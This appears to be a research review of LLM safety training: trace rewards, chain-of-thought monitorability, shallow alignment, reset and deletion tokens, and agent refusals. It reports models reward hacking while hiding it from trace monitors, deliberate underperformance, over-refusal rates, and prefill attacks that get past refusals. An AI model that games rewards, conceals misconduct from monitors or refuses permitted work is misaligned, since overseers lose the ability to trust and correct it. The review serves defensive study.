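R(trace) and R(answer) are safety scores between 0 and 1. R(recognition) is 1 − k/N, where N is the number of sentences in the trace and k is the number before the one where the model first recognises the harm and acts on it. If five sentences of a 20-sentence trace come before that point, R(recognition) is 0.75. If the model never reaches that point, R(recognition) is 0 and the trace gets no reward. For harmless requests, the reward depends only on how helpful the answer is. SARA also uses RECAP's bad openings for half of the training prompts.

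Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with both methods. "Recognition" is the share of traces that pass their test for safety awareness, and "agreement" is the share of replies in which the two verdicts match.

| Setting and method | Recognition | Safe answers | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe opening, RECAP | 57.8% | 99.4% | 70.9% |
| Unsafe opening, SARA | 75.1% | 97.4% | 85.3% |
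| No inserted opening, RECAP | 71.0% | 98.8% | 96.3% |
| No inserted opening, SARA | 72.8% | 95.4% | 96.4% |

When an inserted opening starts the trace badly, SARA makes the trace and the answer agree much more often. Without an inserted opening, agreement barely improves, and the share of safe answers is 3.4 percentage points lower. SARA did help this model answer harmless requests, raising its XSTest score from 76.0 to 88.0, but on a 14-billion-parameter model the two methods scored almost the same.

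Another problem with the recognition figures is that the same judge detects safety-aware sentences in the evaluation and rewards them in training. The judge agreed with human readers 95% of the time, but a model trained against a judge may learn to write sentences that the judge counts as safety-aware, whether or not they are related to the model's decision.

### The trace as evidence

This possibility is the basis of the main objection to training traces for safety. Researchers and companies read traces to find out what a model is doing, and OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* says this may be far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone. The position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025) warns that this ability may be fragile and asks developers to consider how their training decisions affect it. "Chain of thought" is another name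 for the reasoning trace, and "monitorability" means how well a reader can tell from the trace what the model is doing or is about to do.

*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) credits Baker and colleagues (2025) with identifying the danger of "monitor pressure". If training penalises a model whenever a monitor finds something bad in its trace, the model can avoid the penalty either by behaving better or by continuing to behave badly without writing about it. Both earn the same reward, and in both cases the monitor no longer finds anything bad.

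Google has measured this effect. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the company's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, which analyses a small training run that graded the model's traces for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended. Over the run, signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words about hacking in its traces fell by 61%. The share of hacks that the trace didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the traces, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before.

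The objection applies more to some methods in this section than to others. SARA rewards the model for sentences that sound safe, which is close to what Google tested. Deliberative alignment and SafeKey train on example traces, so they influence what a trace looks like, but they don't reward the model for writing a trace that passes a monitor. RECAP grades only the answer, but even that may not fully protect the trace, because the same model writes both. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* lists this as a possible cause of lost monitorability.

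Traces may be losing value as evidence anyway. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examined two indirect measures of monitorability: how well a model can solve problems without a trace, and how well it can control what its trace contains. Models that are better at predicting text before any further training are also better at reasoning without a trace, while reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can increase control over the trace. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their traces. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, which reports lower monitorability than in earlier models.

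The finding about control is a change from March 2026, when OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their traces and that more training after the initial stage made them worse. The finding about reasoning without a trace also matters for refusals, because a model that can work out a user's intent without writing anything down has less need to decide in the trace whether to refuse. If it does discuss the safety policy there, it may be describing a decision it has already made.

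Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues, who train the trace, argue that leaving traces ungraded doesn't keep them informative. In their tests, the model trained with RECAP, which never grades a trace, gave an answer that disagreed with its trace in 29% of replies after an unsafe opening. This is a fair point against treating ungraded traces as reliable, but it doesn't show that SARA's are. A model that always wrote a sentence about harm before refusing would get perfect agreement, even if the sentence played no part in the refusal.

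Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose to reward something other than sounding safe. Their training rewards a trace for its mutual information with the model's own output, which is the amount by which reading the trace reduces uncertainty about the output:

I(trace; output) = H(output) − H(output | trace)

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The method needs no monitor and no labels for good or bad traces, so a model gains nothing by hiding a bad plan that it then carries out. In tests on three models whose traces had become less informative, including one that had learned to hide things from a monitor, the method improved monitorability in all three. It also made unsafe replies easier to predict in models with undamaged traces.

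This answers the objection better than SARA does, because it rewards the trace as much for revealing a harmful answer as for revealing a safe one. It doesn't teach models to refuse, though, so a developer would still need other training for that. The objection also matters less for refusals than for covert misconduct. Anyone can tell from the answer whether a model complied with a harmful request. But if a model deliberately underperforms on a test, its answer may look like an honest mistake, and the trace may be the only evidence that it wasn't. The greater risk in training traces to sound safe on harmful requests is that models will also write safe-sounding traces in cases like this.

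## Evidence that refusal training changes mainly the first few tokens

Shallow safety alignment, the tendency of safety training to change mainly the first few tokens of a reply, underlies SAFEPATH, the forced "I" and RECAP. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) named this weakness in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* and argued that models should be able to refuse at any point in an answer. They credit earlier researchers with noticing parts of the pattern; their own contribution was to measure it for refusals and trace several known weaknesses to it. The paper won one of three Outstanding Paper awards at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference.

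### The measurements on Llama-2 and Gemma

Qi and colleagues compared the chat versions of Meta's Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B with their base models, which had learned to predict text but had received no safety training. On HEx-PHI, a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions, the chat models refused with a few stock openings. Llama-2 began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Gemma began with "I am unable" 96.7%.

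The researchers then started the base models' answers with phrases like these and let the models continue. GPT-4 graded the replies from 1 to 5, and the table shows the share that got the worst grade.

| Opening given to the base model | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
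| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The chat models, with no opening supplied, scored 0% and 2.1%. So a five-word opening made the base models about as safe as the chat models, at least by a measure that ignores partial help. This makes sense because people who write "I apologize, but I cannot" rarely go on to help, and base models are trained on a great deal of what people write. Safety training could therefore get a very good score by teaching a model only the opening.

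To find out whether training really takes this shortcut, Qi and colleagues used KL divergence. They paired each instruction x with a harmful answer y, which came from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo without working safeguards. At each position k in the answer, they computed

D(k) = D( P_chat(· | x, y₁…yₖ₋₁) ‖ P_base(· | x, y₁…yₖ₋₁) )

and averaged the result over all the pairs. Both models read the instruction and the first k − 1 tokens of the harmful answer, and D(k) measures how much their predictions for the next token differ. A chat model that was ready to break off at any point would differ from its base model all the way along. In both Llama-2 and Gemma, the divergence was instead much higher over the first few tokens than later on. After that, the chat model continued a harmful answer much as the base model would. Refusal therefore often fails once an answer has begun compliantly.

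Fine-tuning experiments also provide some causal evidence. Further training on harmful examples raised the rate at which Llama-2's chat model complied with harmful requests from 1.5% to 88.9%. Qi and colleagues repeated this training with a constraint that kept the model's probabilities close to their original values, strongly for the first five tokens and weakly for the rest. The rate then rose to only 4.6%. With the weak constraint on every token, it rose to 86.2%, so nearly all of the protection came from the stronger constraint on the first five tokens.

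They got similar results for training on harmless data, but these are less convincing. Training the model to summarise dialogues raised its harmful compliance rate to 23.4%, or to 3.2% with the constraint. However, the constrained training also began with smaller steps, and smaller steps alone brought the rate down to 3.8%. (They made no difference when the training examples were harmful.)

### Why later tokens hardly change

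Ordinary training gives a model almost no practice at stopping partway through a harmful reply. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example replies, and people don't naturally write examples that give two steps of harmful instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, once the model nearly always opens with a refusal, it produces almost no harmful openings for the training to correct.

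Qi and colleagues illustrate the problem with the probability of a complete harmful answer h:

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) · P(h₂…hₙ | x, h₁)

Training can bring this product to zero by making the first factor zero, even if the second stays at 1. The model would then look perfectly safe in a test that lets it write its own opening, but it would still complete the harmful answer if someone supplied the first token.

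This explains why training rarely affects the later tokens of harmful answers. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, give a reason why the model also learns little from the later tokens of a refusal. In fine-tuning, the loss at each token is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct token. This loss pushes up the token's score in proportion to 1 − p. If the base model gives "I" a probability of 0.02 at the start of a reply, 1 − p is 0.98. If it gives a later word of the refusal a probability of 0.95, because the opening has made that word obvious, 1 − p is only 0.05.

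Lyu and colleagues prove a general version. If the base model gives every token after some point a probability above 1 − ε, then the gradient of its predictions there (how much they respond to a small change in the model's weights) is smaller than C√(2ε), where C is a constant. They tested the assumption on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 256 harmful instructions, each with a refusal and a harmful answer. In both models, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off, for refusals and harmful answers alike. They describe probabilities of around 0.5 as already high for ordinary language, but the proof assumes near-certainty. At 0.5 the training signal is still half its maximum, so the argument explains why the signal weakens but not why so little of it would remain.

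*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) offers an explanation that should apply to any training on next-token prediction, not just to refusals. What a model computes at an early token feeds into its predictions for all the later ones, so early positions receive a training signal from many tokens, while the last position receives one only from its own. Consistent with this, Qi and colleagues cite earlier work in which the differences between base and chat models also faded over the course of ordinary replies. Some of the pattern may therefore come from how language models learn in general, and rewriting the safety examples might not remove all of it.

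### Training on answers that turn into refusals

To give models practice at stopping, Qi and colleagues built 256 training examples, each with a harmful instruction, a harmful answer and a refusal. The model is given the instruction and the first k tokens of the harmful answer, and learns to continue with the refusal. Half the time k is zero, which gives an ordinary refusal. Otherwise k is a random number from 1 to 100. Such examples don't turn up in ordinary training data because the text is incoherent, with a harmful answer that breaks off mid-sentence and a refusal that follows.

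The researchers mixed in harmless instructions x′ with the model's own original answers y′, so that it wouldn't change its behaviour elsewhere. The total loss was

L = 0.2 · E[−ln P(r | x, h₁…hₖ)] + 0.8 · E[−ln P(y′ | x′)]

where E is the average over the examples. The first term covers only the refusal. As in RECAP, which later applied much the same idea to reasoning traces, the model never learns to write the harmful start itself. The start does stay in the reply, though, whereas a reset token would let the model discard it.

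Before this training, Llama-2's chat model gave a harmful answer 42.1% of the time when the first five tokens of a harmful answer were already written for it, and 57.0% of the time when the first 40 were. After the training, these rates fell to 2.8% and 4.5%. The harmful compliance rate on HEx-PHI also fell for two other kinds of attack, from 36.5% to 18.4% and from 54.9% to 11.3%.

The KL divergence on later tokens also rose. In the 2025 conference version, Qi and colleagues caution that this alone would prove little, because KL divergence measures how much a model has changed, not whether it has become safer. A model that had learned to continue harmful answers in rhyme would also diverge from its base model at every token.

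The model lost little of its general ability. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow instructions, fell from 51.8% to 49.5%, and its scores on five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming changed by 1.3 points or less. None of these tests measures over-refusal. Two of the senior researchers were more cautious when O'Regan (2025) interviewed them for Princeton University's *Why it’s so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots*. Peter Henderson called the trade-off between safety and usefulness "a careful balancing act", and Prateek Mittal said that deeper alignment was necessary but not sufficient for stronger defences.

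Qi and colleagues also had to add their examples to a model that Meta had already safety-trained, because they had no access to Meta's training data and pipeline. They call this "inherently sub-optimal". Using such examples from the beginning might work better, but they couldn't test that.

### How the remedy holds up at greater depth

The longest harmful start in that training was 100 tokens. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) tested harmful starts ranging from a few dozen to 2,500 tokens. It let models continue from each start and searched the next 50 tokens for a refusal phrase such as "I cannot".

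On AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, refusal rates for most models without the remedy fell from nearly 100% to below 10% after only 25 tokens. These models included OpenAI's gpt-oss, so deliberative alignment evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will stop an answer already under way. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate fell more slowly, but it was below 25% after 100 tokens. The method would miss refusals that used unusual wording or came after the 50 tokens, but these seem unlikely to account for such large drops.

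Zhang and colleagues also applied the remedy of Qi and colleagues to Gemma-2-9B. After 500 harmful tokens, the model refused between 47.0% and 61.3% of the time on four benchmarks, compared with at most 1.3% for the original model. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the remedy only moves the point of failure deeper into the answer. That seems a little harsh, since the model still refused about half the time after a harmful start five times as long as the longest in the original training. But the results do suggest that the model had not learned a general rule of stopping whenever it notices harm.

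The improvement was also fragile. After 50 steps of further training on harmless instructions, the Gemma model's refusal rate at 100 tokens fell from 90% to 10%. Qi and colleagues had found their version of Llama-2 more durable than the original. After training on dialogue summaries, its harmful compliance rate was 2.1%, compared with 23.4% for the original. However, they tested ordinary requests with no harmful start. The results may differ because further training weakens the ability to recover before it affects the opening refusal, or because the models themselves differ.

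Zhang and colleagues report that the remedy often makes models refuse harmless questions at double-digit rates. But in their detailed results, Gemma refused 12.8% of the harmless prompts in XSTest with the remedy and 14.0% without it. They do report an increase in over-refusal for Llama-2, so the effect may depend on the model.

### Bringing the opening refusal back later

Zhang and colleagues propose Any-Depth Alignment, a method that takes advantage of shallow alignment without changing the model's weights. Chat software marks the start of each of the model's replies with a short header. In safety training, refusals nearly always come straight after this header. Zhang and colleagues reasoned that the model's tendency to refuse had become tied to the header, and that inserting it again partway through an answer might bring the refusal back.

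In the simpler version, the software copies the answer at regular intervals, such as every 100 tokens. It adds the header to the copy and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the software stops the answer and returns the refusal. Otherwise it discards the copy and lets the answer continue. With this check, Gemma-2-9B refused between 79.2% and 93.6% of the time after 500 harmful tokens, and Claude Sonnet 4 more than 95% of the time. The check needs no training, but it depends on the model's existing alignment and worked less well for the DeepSeek model.

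The second version replaces the 20 tokens with a probe, which reads the model's activations at the inserted header and classifies the partial answer as harmful or harmless. Zhang and colleagues trained it on 30,000 conversations, sampling each answer every 25 tokens. Its validation accuracy was above 99.5%, and it caught nearly 100% of harmful answers at every depth up to 2,500 tokens, including those of the DeepSeek model. Probes that read the activations at the answer's last token did consistently worse. The information about harm was therefore present in the model while it was complying, but the header made it much easier to read.

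This probe, like the one Yin and colleagues ran along reasoning traces, may detect harmful subject matter rather than anything like a decision to refuse. That hardly matters for a practical safeguard, but it matters more for the claim that the method "unlocks" the model's own alignment. The simpler version, in which the model itself writes the refusal, supports that claim better.

Each probe check takes roughly 25 milliseconds, about as long as writing one more token, regardless of the answer's length. A separate safety model that rereads the whole text takes nearly 500 milliseconds for an answer of 10,000 tokens. On XSTest, the probe wrongly flagged 0.4% of harmless prompts. This rate can't be compared directly with Gemma's own over-refusal rate of 14.0%, because it counts only the refusals that the probe triggers, and users would still get Gemma's own refusals too.

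Some harmful text can still reach the user between checks. The probe also needs access to activations, which companies that sell closed models don't usually give to outside developers. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can switch the checks off.

### Where refusal sits inside the model

Refusal could also be shallow in the sense that it depends on only a few of a model's internal parts. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, examined how the training method affects this. They trained the base version of each of three models in three ways. The first was ordinary fine-tuning on example replies. The second added written reasoning about safety before each decision. The third was ORPO, which trains on pairs of replies and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one.

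| Model and training | Harmful compliance, StrongReject | Harmful compliance, WildJailbreak | Over-refusal, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary | 34.3% | 47.8% | 59.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with reasoning | 6.7% | 45.3% | 42.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ORPO | 1.2% | 21.8% | 34.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B, ordinary | 31.0% | 44.2% | 36.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, with reasoning | 7.9% | 38.6% | 0.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B, ORPO | 0.0% | 3.4% | 31.6% |
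| Qwen3-8B, ordinary | 7.4% | 35.3% | 62.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 4.3% | 36.6% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, ORPO | 3.8% | 18.8% | 32.0% |

Ordinary fine-tuning did worst in almost every comparison. Adding reasoning reduced over-refusal in all three models and reduced harmful compliance on StrongReject, but it helped little with the disguised requests in WildJailbreak. ORPO handled those best, but it also used a different mix of training data, so the method may not explain all of the improvement.

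Nguyen and colleagues computed the difference between the average activations on harmful and harmless prompts at each layer. After ordinary fine-tuning and ORPO, this difference peaked around layers 22 to 30 in Llama and Qwen, then declined in later layers. After training with reasoning, it rose gradually through the network without a sharp peak. Nguyen and colleagues take this as a sign that training with reasoning spreads refusal across layers.

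The same researchers also used activation patching. They copied the activations of one component from one prompt's run into another's and measured how much the model's tendency to refuse changed. In the Llama model trained with reasoning, a single component in layer 31 had the dominant effect, at 0.90 on a normalised scale. So the signal that separates harmful from harmless prompts may be spread over many layers while refusal still depends heavily on one of them.

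Nguyen and colleagues conclude that no method achieved all three properties they wanted: refusal that doesn't rest on a few components, safety without a loss of ability, and behaviour that small edits can correct. This is useful evidence about fragility, but it doesn't test Qi and colleagues' claim, which is about positions in the text. A model could spread refusal evenly over all its layers and still refuse only at the first token.

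### How far the finding extends to newer models

The original KL measurements used models released in 2023 and 2024. Repeating them requires full next-token probabilities from both the base model and the chat model, so outside researchers can do it only for open-weight models. For closed models, they can only check whether refusal fades as an answer gets longer. Zhang and colleagues found this fading in Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025 and the only closed model they tested, but fading alone doesn't show how training changed the model's probabilities at each token.

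More recent KL measurements suggest that shallow alignment results from particular training methods and isn't inevitable. Ma and colleagues found that ShallowDefend moved the divergence from the opening words to the assessment and decision. *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains reasoning models to reason about safety, reports that divergence from the base model is high throughout its safety examples and very low on general ones. The low divergence on general text makes it less likely that the training changed how the model writes everything. But a model that has learned to discuss safety at length will also differ from its base model at many tokens, whether or not it can stop a harmful answer halfway. High divergence late in a trace doesn't show that the model is still undecided there either, since reasoning models may also decide early whether to refuse.

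## Training a model to take back a harmful start

Qi and colleagues trained models to break off a harmful answer and refuse, but the harmful text stayed in the reply. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) at Meta proposed in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* that the model instead discard what it has written and start again. They assume that safety training will never prevent every harmful answer, because users can phrase, translate or encode a request in too many ways. They hypothesize that a model can judge an answer more easily once part of it is written. A request may look harmless or confusing until the first two sentences of the answer make the problem obvious.

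One method adds a reset token to the model's vocabulary. When the model writes this token, the software returns only the text after it. The model can still read the discarded text, which may help it write a safer second attempt. The design assumes at most one reset per reply, which lets developers use standard training methods.

### How a model learns to reset

The training needs prompts that have both a safe and an unsafe answer. Developers often have these already, because they sample several answers to a prompt and ask people to compare them. Ordinary fine-tuning discards the unsafe answer, but Zhang and colleagues cut it off at random points and gave each piece to Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, until the classifier labelled one unsafe. The model has nothing unsafe to recognise if the cut comes too early, and it learns to generate unnecessary tokens before it resets if the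 cut comes too late.

The loss for the safety examples in fine-tuning is

L = −E[ln P(reset, s | x, u)] − E[ln P(s | x)]

where x is the request, u is the unsafe start and s is the safe answer. The first term trains the model to reset after an unsafe start and then give the safe answer. The second is ordinary fine-tuning on safe answers. As in the method of Qi and colleagues, the model doesn't learn to write the unsafe start.

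Fine-tuning alone achieved little. Afterwards, Llama-3-8B reset on only 0.2% of safety prompts and Gemma-2-2B on 2.4%. The second stage was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which, like ORPO, trains on pairs of better and worse replies. There were two kinds of pair:

- After an unsafe start, a reset and a safe answer beat the rest of the unsafe answer.
- After a safe start, the rest of the safe answer beats a reset and an unsafe answer.

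Both replies in a pair begin with the same unsafe text. DPO compares their probabilities as a ratio, so the shared opening cancels out. Training therefore acts on what the model writes next and doesn't reward the unsafe start.

In the pairs that discourage needless resets, the worse reply contains both a needless reset and an unsafe answer, so a model can learn to avoid the unsafe answer and still reset too often. Zhang and colleagues mention a stricter pair in which both answers are safe and the worse reply's only fault is a needless reset, but they didn't try it.

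### What the resets gained and cost

Zhang and colleagues trained base models on 12,260 pairs of general replies and 1,367 pairs about safety. They then tested the models on 1,033 prompts from four safety benchmarks. The table shows the share of replies that Llama Guard 2 labelled unsafe.

| Training | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 5.3% | 10.6% |
| Fine-tuning with resets | 4.8% | 9.0% |
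| Fine-tuning and DPO | 5.2% | 10.8% |
| Fine-tuning and DPO with resets | 1.5% | 6.1% |

Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the full method cut violations from 5.3% to 1.5% in Llama and from 10.6% to 6.1% in Gemma. (The abstract gives Llama's baseline as 6.1%, but in the full results that figure is Gemma's final rate.) Llama Guard 2 both selected the unsafe starts for training and judged the final replies, so the models may partly have learned to avoid what this classifier flags.

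Resets helped more when the software picked tokens with some randomness instead of always taking the most probable one. The rate of violations rose from 5.2% to 14.4% in the Llama model without resets, but only from 1.5% to 2.8% in the model with resets. When the researchers sampled ten replies to each prompt, the model without resets gave at least one unsafe reply to 66% of the prompts, compared with 16% for the model with resets. This makes sense, since random sampling can produce a bad start by chance, and a reset gives the model a second attempt.

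Resets also helped when an attacker supplied the start of a harmful answer, cutting Llama's harmful compliance rate from 85.0% to 2.6%. Against long jailbreak prompts generated by an automated search, the rate fell only from 84.0% to 37.0%. The researchers say their models are still far from adequately robust.

On MT-Bench, a test of helpfulness in conversation, Llama's score rose from 6.68 to 7.12 and Gemma's fell from 5.20 to 4.96. Neither this test nor the safety benchmarks measure over-refusal, so the results don't show whether resets replace some good answers to risky-sounding questions with refusals.

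The models reset too often. After DPO, Llama reset on 49.9% of the safety prompts and Gemma on 60.6%. Llama without resets had given unsafe replies to only about 5% of them, so most of these resets probably discarded text that wasn't leading to harm. In one example, the model refused ("I'm afraid I can't let you do that, Dave"), then reset and refused again. But in another, it wrote a full threatening message without resetting.

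On the safety prompts, the first useful token arrived about a second later on average, and the models produced about 12% fewer useful tokens per second. The slowdown is much smaller in ordinary conversations because the models rarely reset in them.

A provider can also change how often the model resets without retraining it. Before picking each token, the software adds a constant b, called a logit bias, to the reset token's score. This multiplies the odds of a reset by eᵇ. With b = −5, the odds fall by a factor of about 148. A reset probability of 50% drops to 0.7%, but one of 99.9% drops only to 87%. The bias therefore removes uncertain resets and keeps most of the confident ones.

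In the Llama tests, a bias of −5 removed most of the delay with little loss of safety. A bias of −20, which should prevent nearly all resets, roughly doubled the violation rate, to about 3%. That is still below the 5.2% rate of the model without resets, so the training may also have made some first attempts safer.

### Deleting only the harmful part

Resetting is wasteful when a long answer has one bad sentence. Sel, Li and colleagues (2025), in *BSAFE*, give the example of a model that writes pages of good code and then adds an offensive comment. The user asked for nothing harmful, so a refusal would be wrong, and starting again would throw away the code. They trained models to replace only the harmful passage:

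1. The model writes a token that announces a correction.
2. It copies out the harmful passage word for word, which identifies the text to remove.
3. It writes a second token, followed by a safe replacement.
4. It continues with the answer.

Each safety policy can have its own tokens, and a provider can set a separate bias for each. For instance, a service for medical researchers could switch off corrections of medical information but keep corrections of racist content.

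To make training data, Sel and colleagues had Gemma-2-27B write 128,000 questions and answers that included harmful sentences and corrections. They tested Gemma-2-9B on 100 partial answers that started helpfully and turned toxic. The instruction-tuned model continued harmfully 52% of the time, compared with 45% for a model trained to reset and 9% for the BSAFE model.

The difference is large but hard to interpret. The researchers attribute the reset method in this test to Qi and colleagues, who didn't use a reset token. The method from Meta might have scored differently. The test answers also had much the same form as BSAFE's training data, which would favour BSAFE.

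Sel and colleagues also used the correction tokens to protect a model during further training. Qi and colleagues had protected models by constraining mainly the first few tokens. Sel and colleagues instead trained the model to keep the original BSAFE model's probabilities for the correction tokens at any position where their combined probability was above 1%. They fine-tuned a model with each method on 100 harmful examples, then tested both models on HEx-PHI with part of a harmful answer already written. The harmful compliance rate was 7.7% with the new method and 80.3% with the constraint on the first tokens.

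BSAFE has two practical problems. To remove a 40-token passage, the model has to write those 40 tokens again. The training data also made ordinary answers worse, although scores on the original mathematics tests barely changed. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2026) compared a model trained on this kind of data with an ordinary instruction-tuned model on chat requests, and a judge preferred the BSAFE model's answers only 28.2% of the time.

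The new method lets the model retract a harmful passage without copying it. The model writes one token for the type of violation and another for the number of tokens to delete. The software removes that many tokens from the output, and the model continues from there. The method used an average of 73 fewer tokens per correction than BSAFE, saving roughly 2.5 to 3.5 seconds on a hosted model.

They also reversed the way they made training data. They took a good answer from the model they were training and inserted a harmful passage where it fitted the context. The original answer then showed exactly how much to delete and how to continue. After training on this data, the model won 49.4% of the chat comparisons, so its answers were about as good as before.

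Next came reinforcement learning on the model's own replies. A second model, the critic, looked for violations and determined the reward:

| What the model did | Reward |
|---|---|
| Wrote a safe reply without deleting anything | +1 |
| Left a violation in the reply without deleting anything | −1 |
| Deleted a violation and continued safely and usefully | +1 |
| Deleted a violation but continued badly | −0.2 |
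| Deleted text that contained no violation | −0.5 |

The last row covers a case missing from Meta's preference pairs, because the model loses reward for a needless deletion even if the final reply is safe. The Llama-3-8B results show how much each stage lowered the harmful compliance rate.

| Training | Harmful requests | Harmful text inserted partway |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | 27% | 81% |
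| Reinforcement learning without deletion | 25% | 61% |
| Fine-tuning with deletion | 16% | 5% |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with deletion | 1% | 3% |

Fine-tuning alone was nearly enough when someone else had inserted the harmful text, as in the fine-tuning examples. Reinforcement learning produced most of the improvement when the model had to catch its own mistakes. Even with a weaker critic that was right 82% of the time, the models complied with only 2% to 4% of ordinary harmful requests.

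Sel and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning also teaches the model to avoid writing harmful text in the first place, but their results give this only modest support. When they blocked the deletion tokens in one trained model, its harmful compliance rate rose from 1% to 18%, not far below the 22% for reinforcement learning without deletion. Apparently the model still began many harmful answers and then took them back. The reward scheme allows this because a successful correction gets the same reward as a reply that was safe throughout.

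The researchers argue that full resets waste useful text, but they didn't include a reset token in these comparisons. Scores hardly changed on their tests of general ability, which cover knowledge, reasoning and mathematics but not over-refusal.

### Recovering inside a reasoning trace

A reasoning model can also abandon a harmful plan in its trace, and RECAP trains this ability with bad openings from other models. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-ReSET* that these openings cover too few of the model's own mistakes, especially as those mistakes change during training.

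Self-ReSET collects the model's own failures. At each token of a reasoning trace, a streaming classifier labels the text so far as safe or unsafe. If it gives two unsafe labels in a row, the software cuts the trace at the first unsafe token and stores the beginning. The model later continues from that point and earns a reward only if its final answer is safe and, for harmless requests, not a refusal. The store has a fixed size and drops its oldest entries first, so the examples reflect the model's current mistakes.

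Qwen3-8B's share of safe answers on WildJailbreak rose from 56.0% to 95.1%, compared with 80.2% after RECAP. The advantage over RECAP was much smaller for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from R1 (94.6% against 93.0%). Over-refusal changed little. Qwen's score for answering the harmless prompts in XSTest fell from 98.8 to 96.4, while Llama's rose from 96.4 to 98.4. Neither model did worse on AIME.

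Recovery still requires the model to recognise that something is wrong. The researchers also tested traces in which the harmful aim appeared gradually, through reasonable-looking steps. The distilled Llama model answered safely in only 37% of these cases, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in 23.5%. RECAP did worse, at 10.5% and 2% respectively.

### What a model cannot take back

A reset can remove text from the screen, but the user may already have read or copied it. To prevent this, a provider has to hold back some of the answer. Sel and colleagues say that a small buffer would allow nearly real-time correction, but they don't give its size. Suppose the software holds back the latest 40 tokens and the model writes 60 harmful tokens before deleting them. The user will have seen the first 20. A buffer of 100 tokens would have hidden all 60, but it would delay the text by one second if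 the model writes 100 tokens a second.

A full reset is harder to hide because it can come at any point. To guarantee that the user never sees discarded text, the provider has to hold back the whole answer until it is finished. Buffering doesn't help when users run an open-weight model themselves, since the model's raw output still contains the discarded text.

The problem is worse for agents, models that act through tools such as email, web browsers or robot arms. If an agent sends an email and then resets, the recipient still has the email. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks with simulated tools. It counted a refusal as delayed if the agent had used at least one tool first. Only a small share of refusals were delayed, though the share grew when the researchers added a lot of irrelevant text to the prompt,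 especially for Grok 4 Fast. They suggest that an agent may be willing to search for harmful material but refuse to post it.

The way researchers count refusals can hide this partial harm. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper that also uses AgentHarm, counts the share of runs that end in a refusal. By that measure, an agent that takes three harmful steps and declines the fourth has refused. The paper also reports scores for the harm done, which makes the refusal rate easier to interpret.

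Ma, Zhu and colleagues measured partial harm directly in *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (2025). They gave eight models 375 harmful tasks with simulated tools and labelled each step as harmful or harmless. The last column of the table shows the average share of a task's harmful steps that the agent carried out.

| Model | Refused before acting | Refused after starting | Harmful steps carried out |
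|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 57.1% | 13.7% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 38.7% | 40.0% | 13.2% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 72.3% | 2.1% | 24.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.9% | 1.6% | 55.7% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 26.1% | 1.1% | 68.9% |

GPT-5 made about three quarters of its refusals after starting the task. Qwen3-235B-Instruct refused almost as many tasks, nearly always at once, yet GPT-5 did less harm. Evidently GPT-5 often took harmless steps first and stopped before the harmful ones. Even if all of its harmful steps came from tasks it later refused, it would have carried out only about 24% of those tasks' harmful steps.

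Ma and colleagues credit the low harm to GPT-5's ability to stop in time, but that can't be the whole explanation. GPT-5 never refused 23.7% of the tasks. If it had finished every harmful step in those, its average harm would have been at least 23.7%, so it must have left many of those tasks incomplete. They also note that agents sometimes appear to refuse a complex task when they have failed to plan it, so some late refusals may have little to do with safety.

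Newer models don't reliably stop partway either, at least when they control robots. In *Look Before You Jump In*, Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, in simulated household scenes. For example, a model might be told to close a microwave while a cat is in the way of the door. When the models refused because of the danger, they did so at the first step 88% of the time, before the robot's arm moved. They caused harm in 37.4% of runs, including any in which they refused afterwards.

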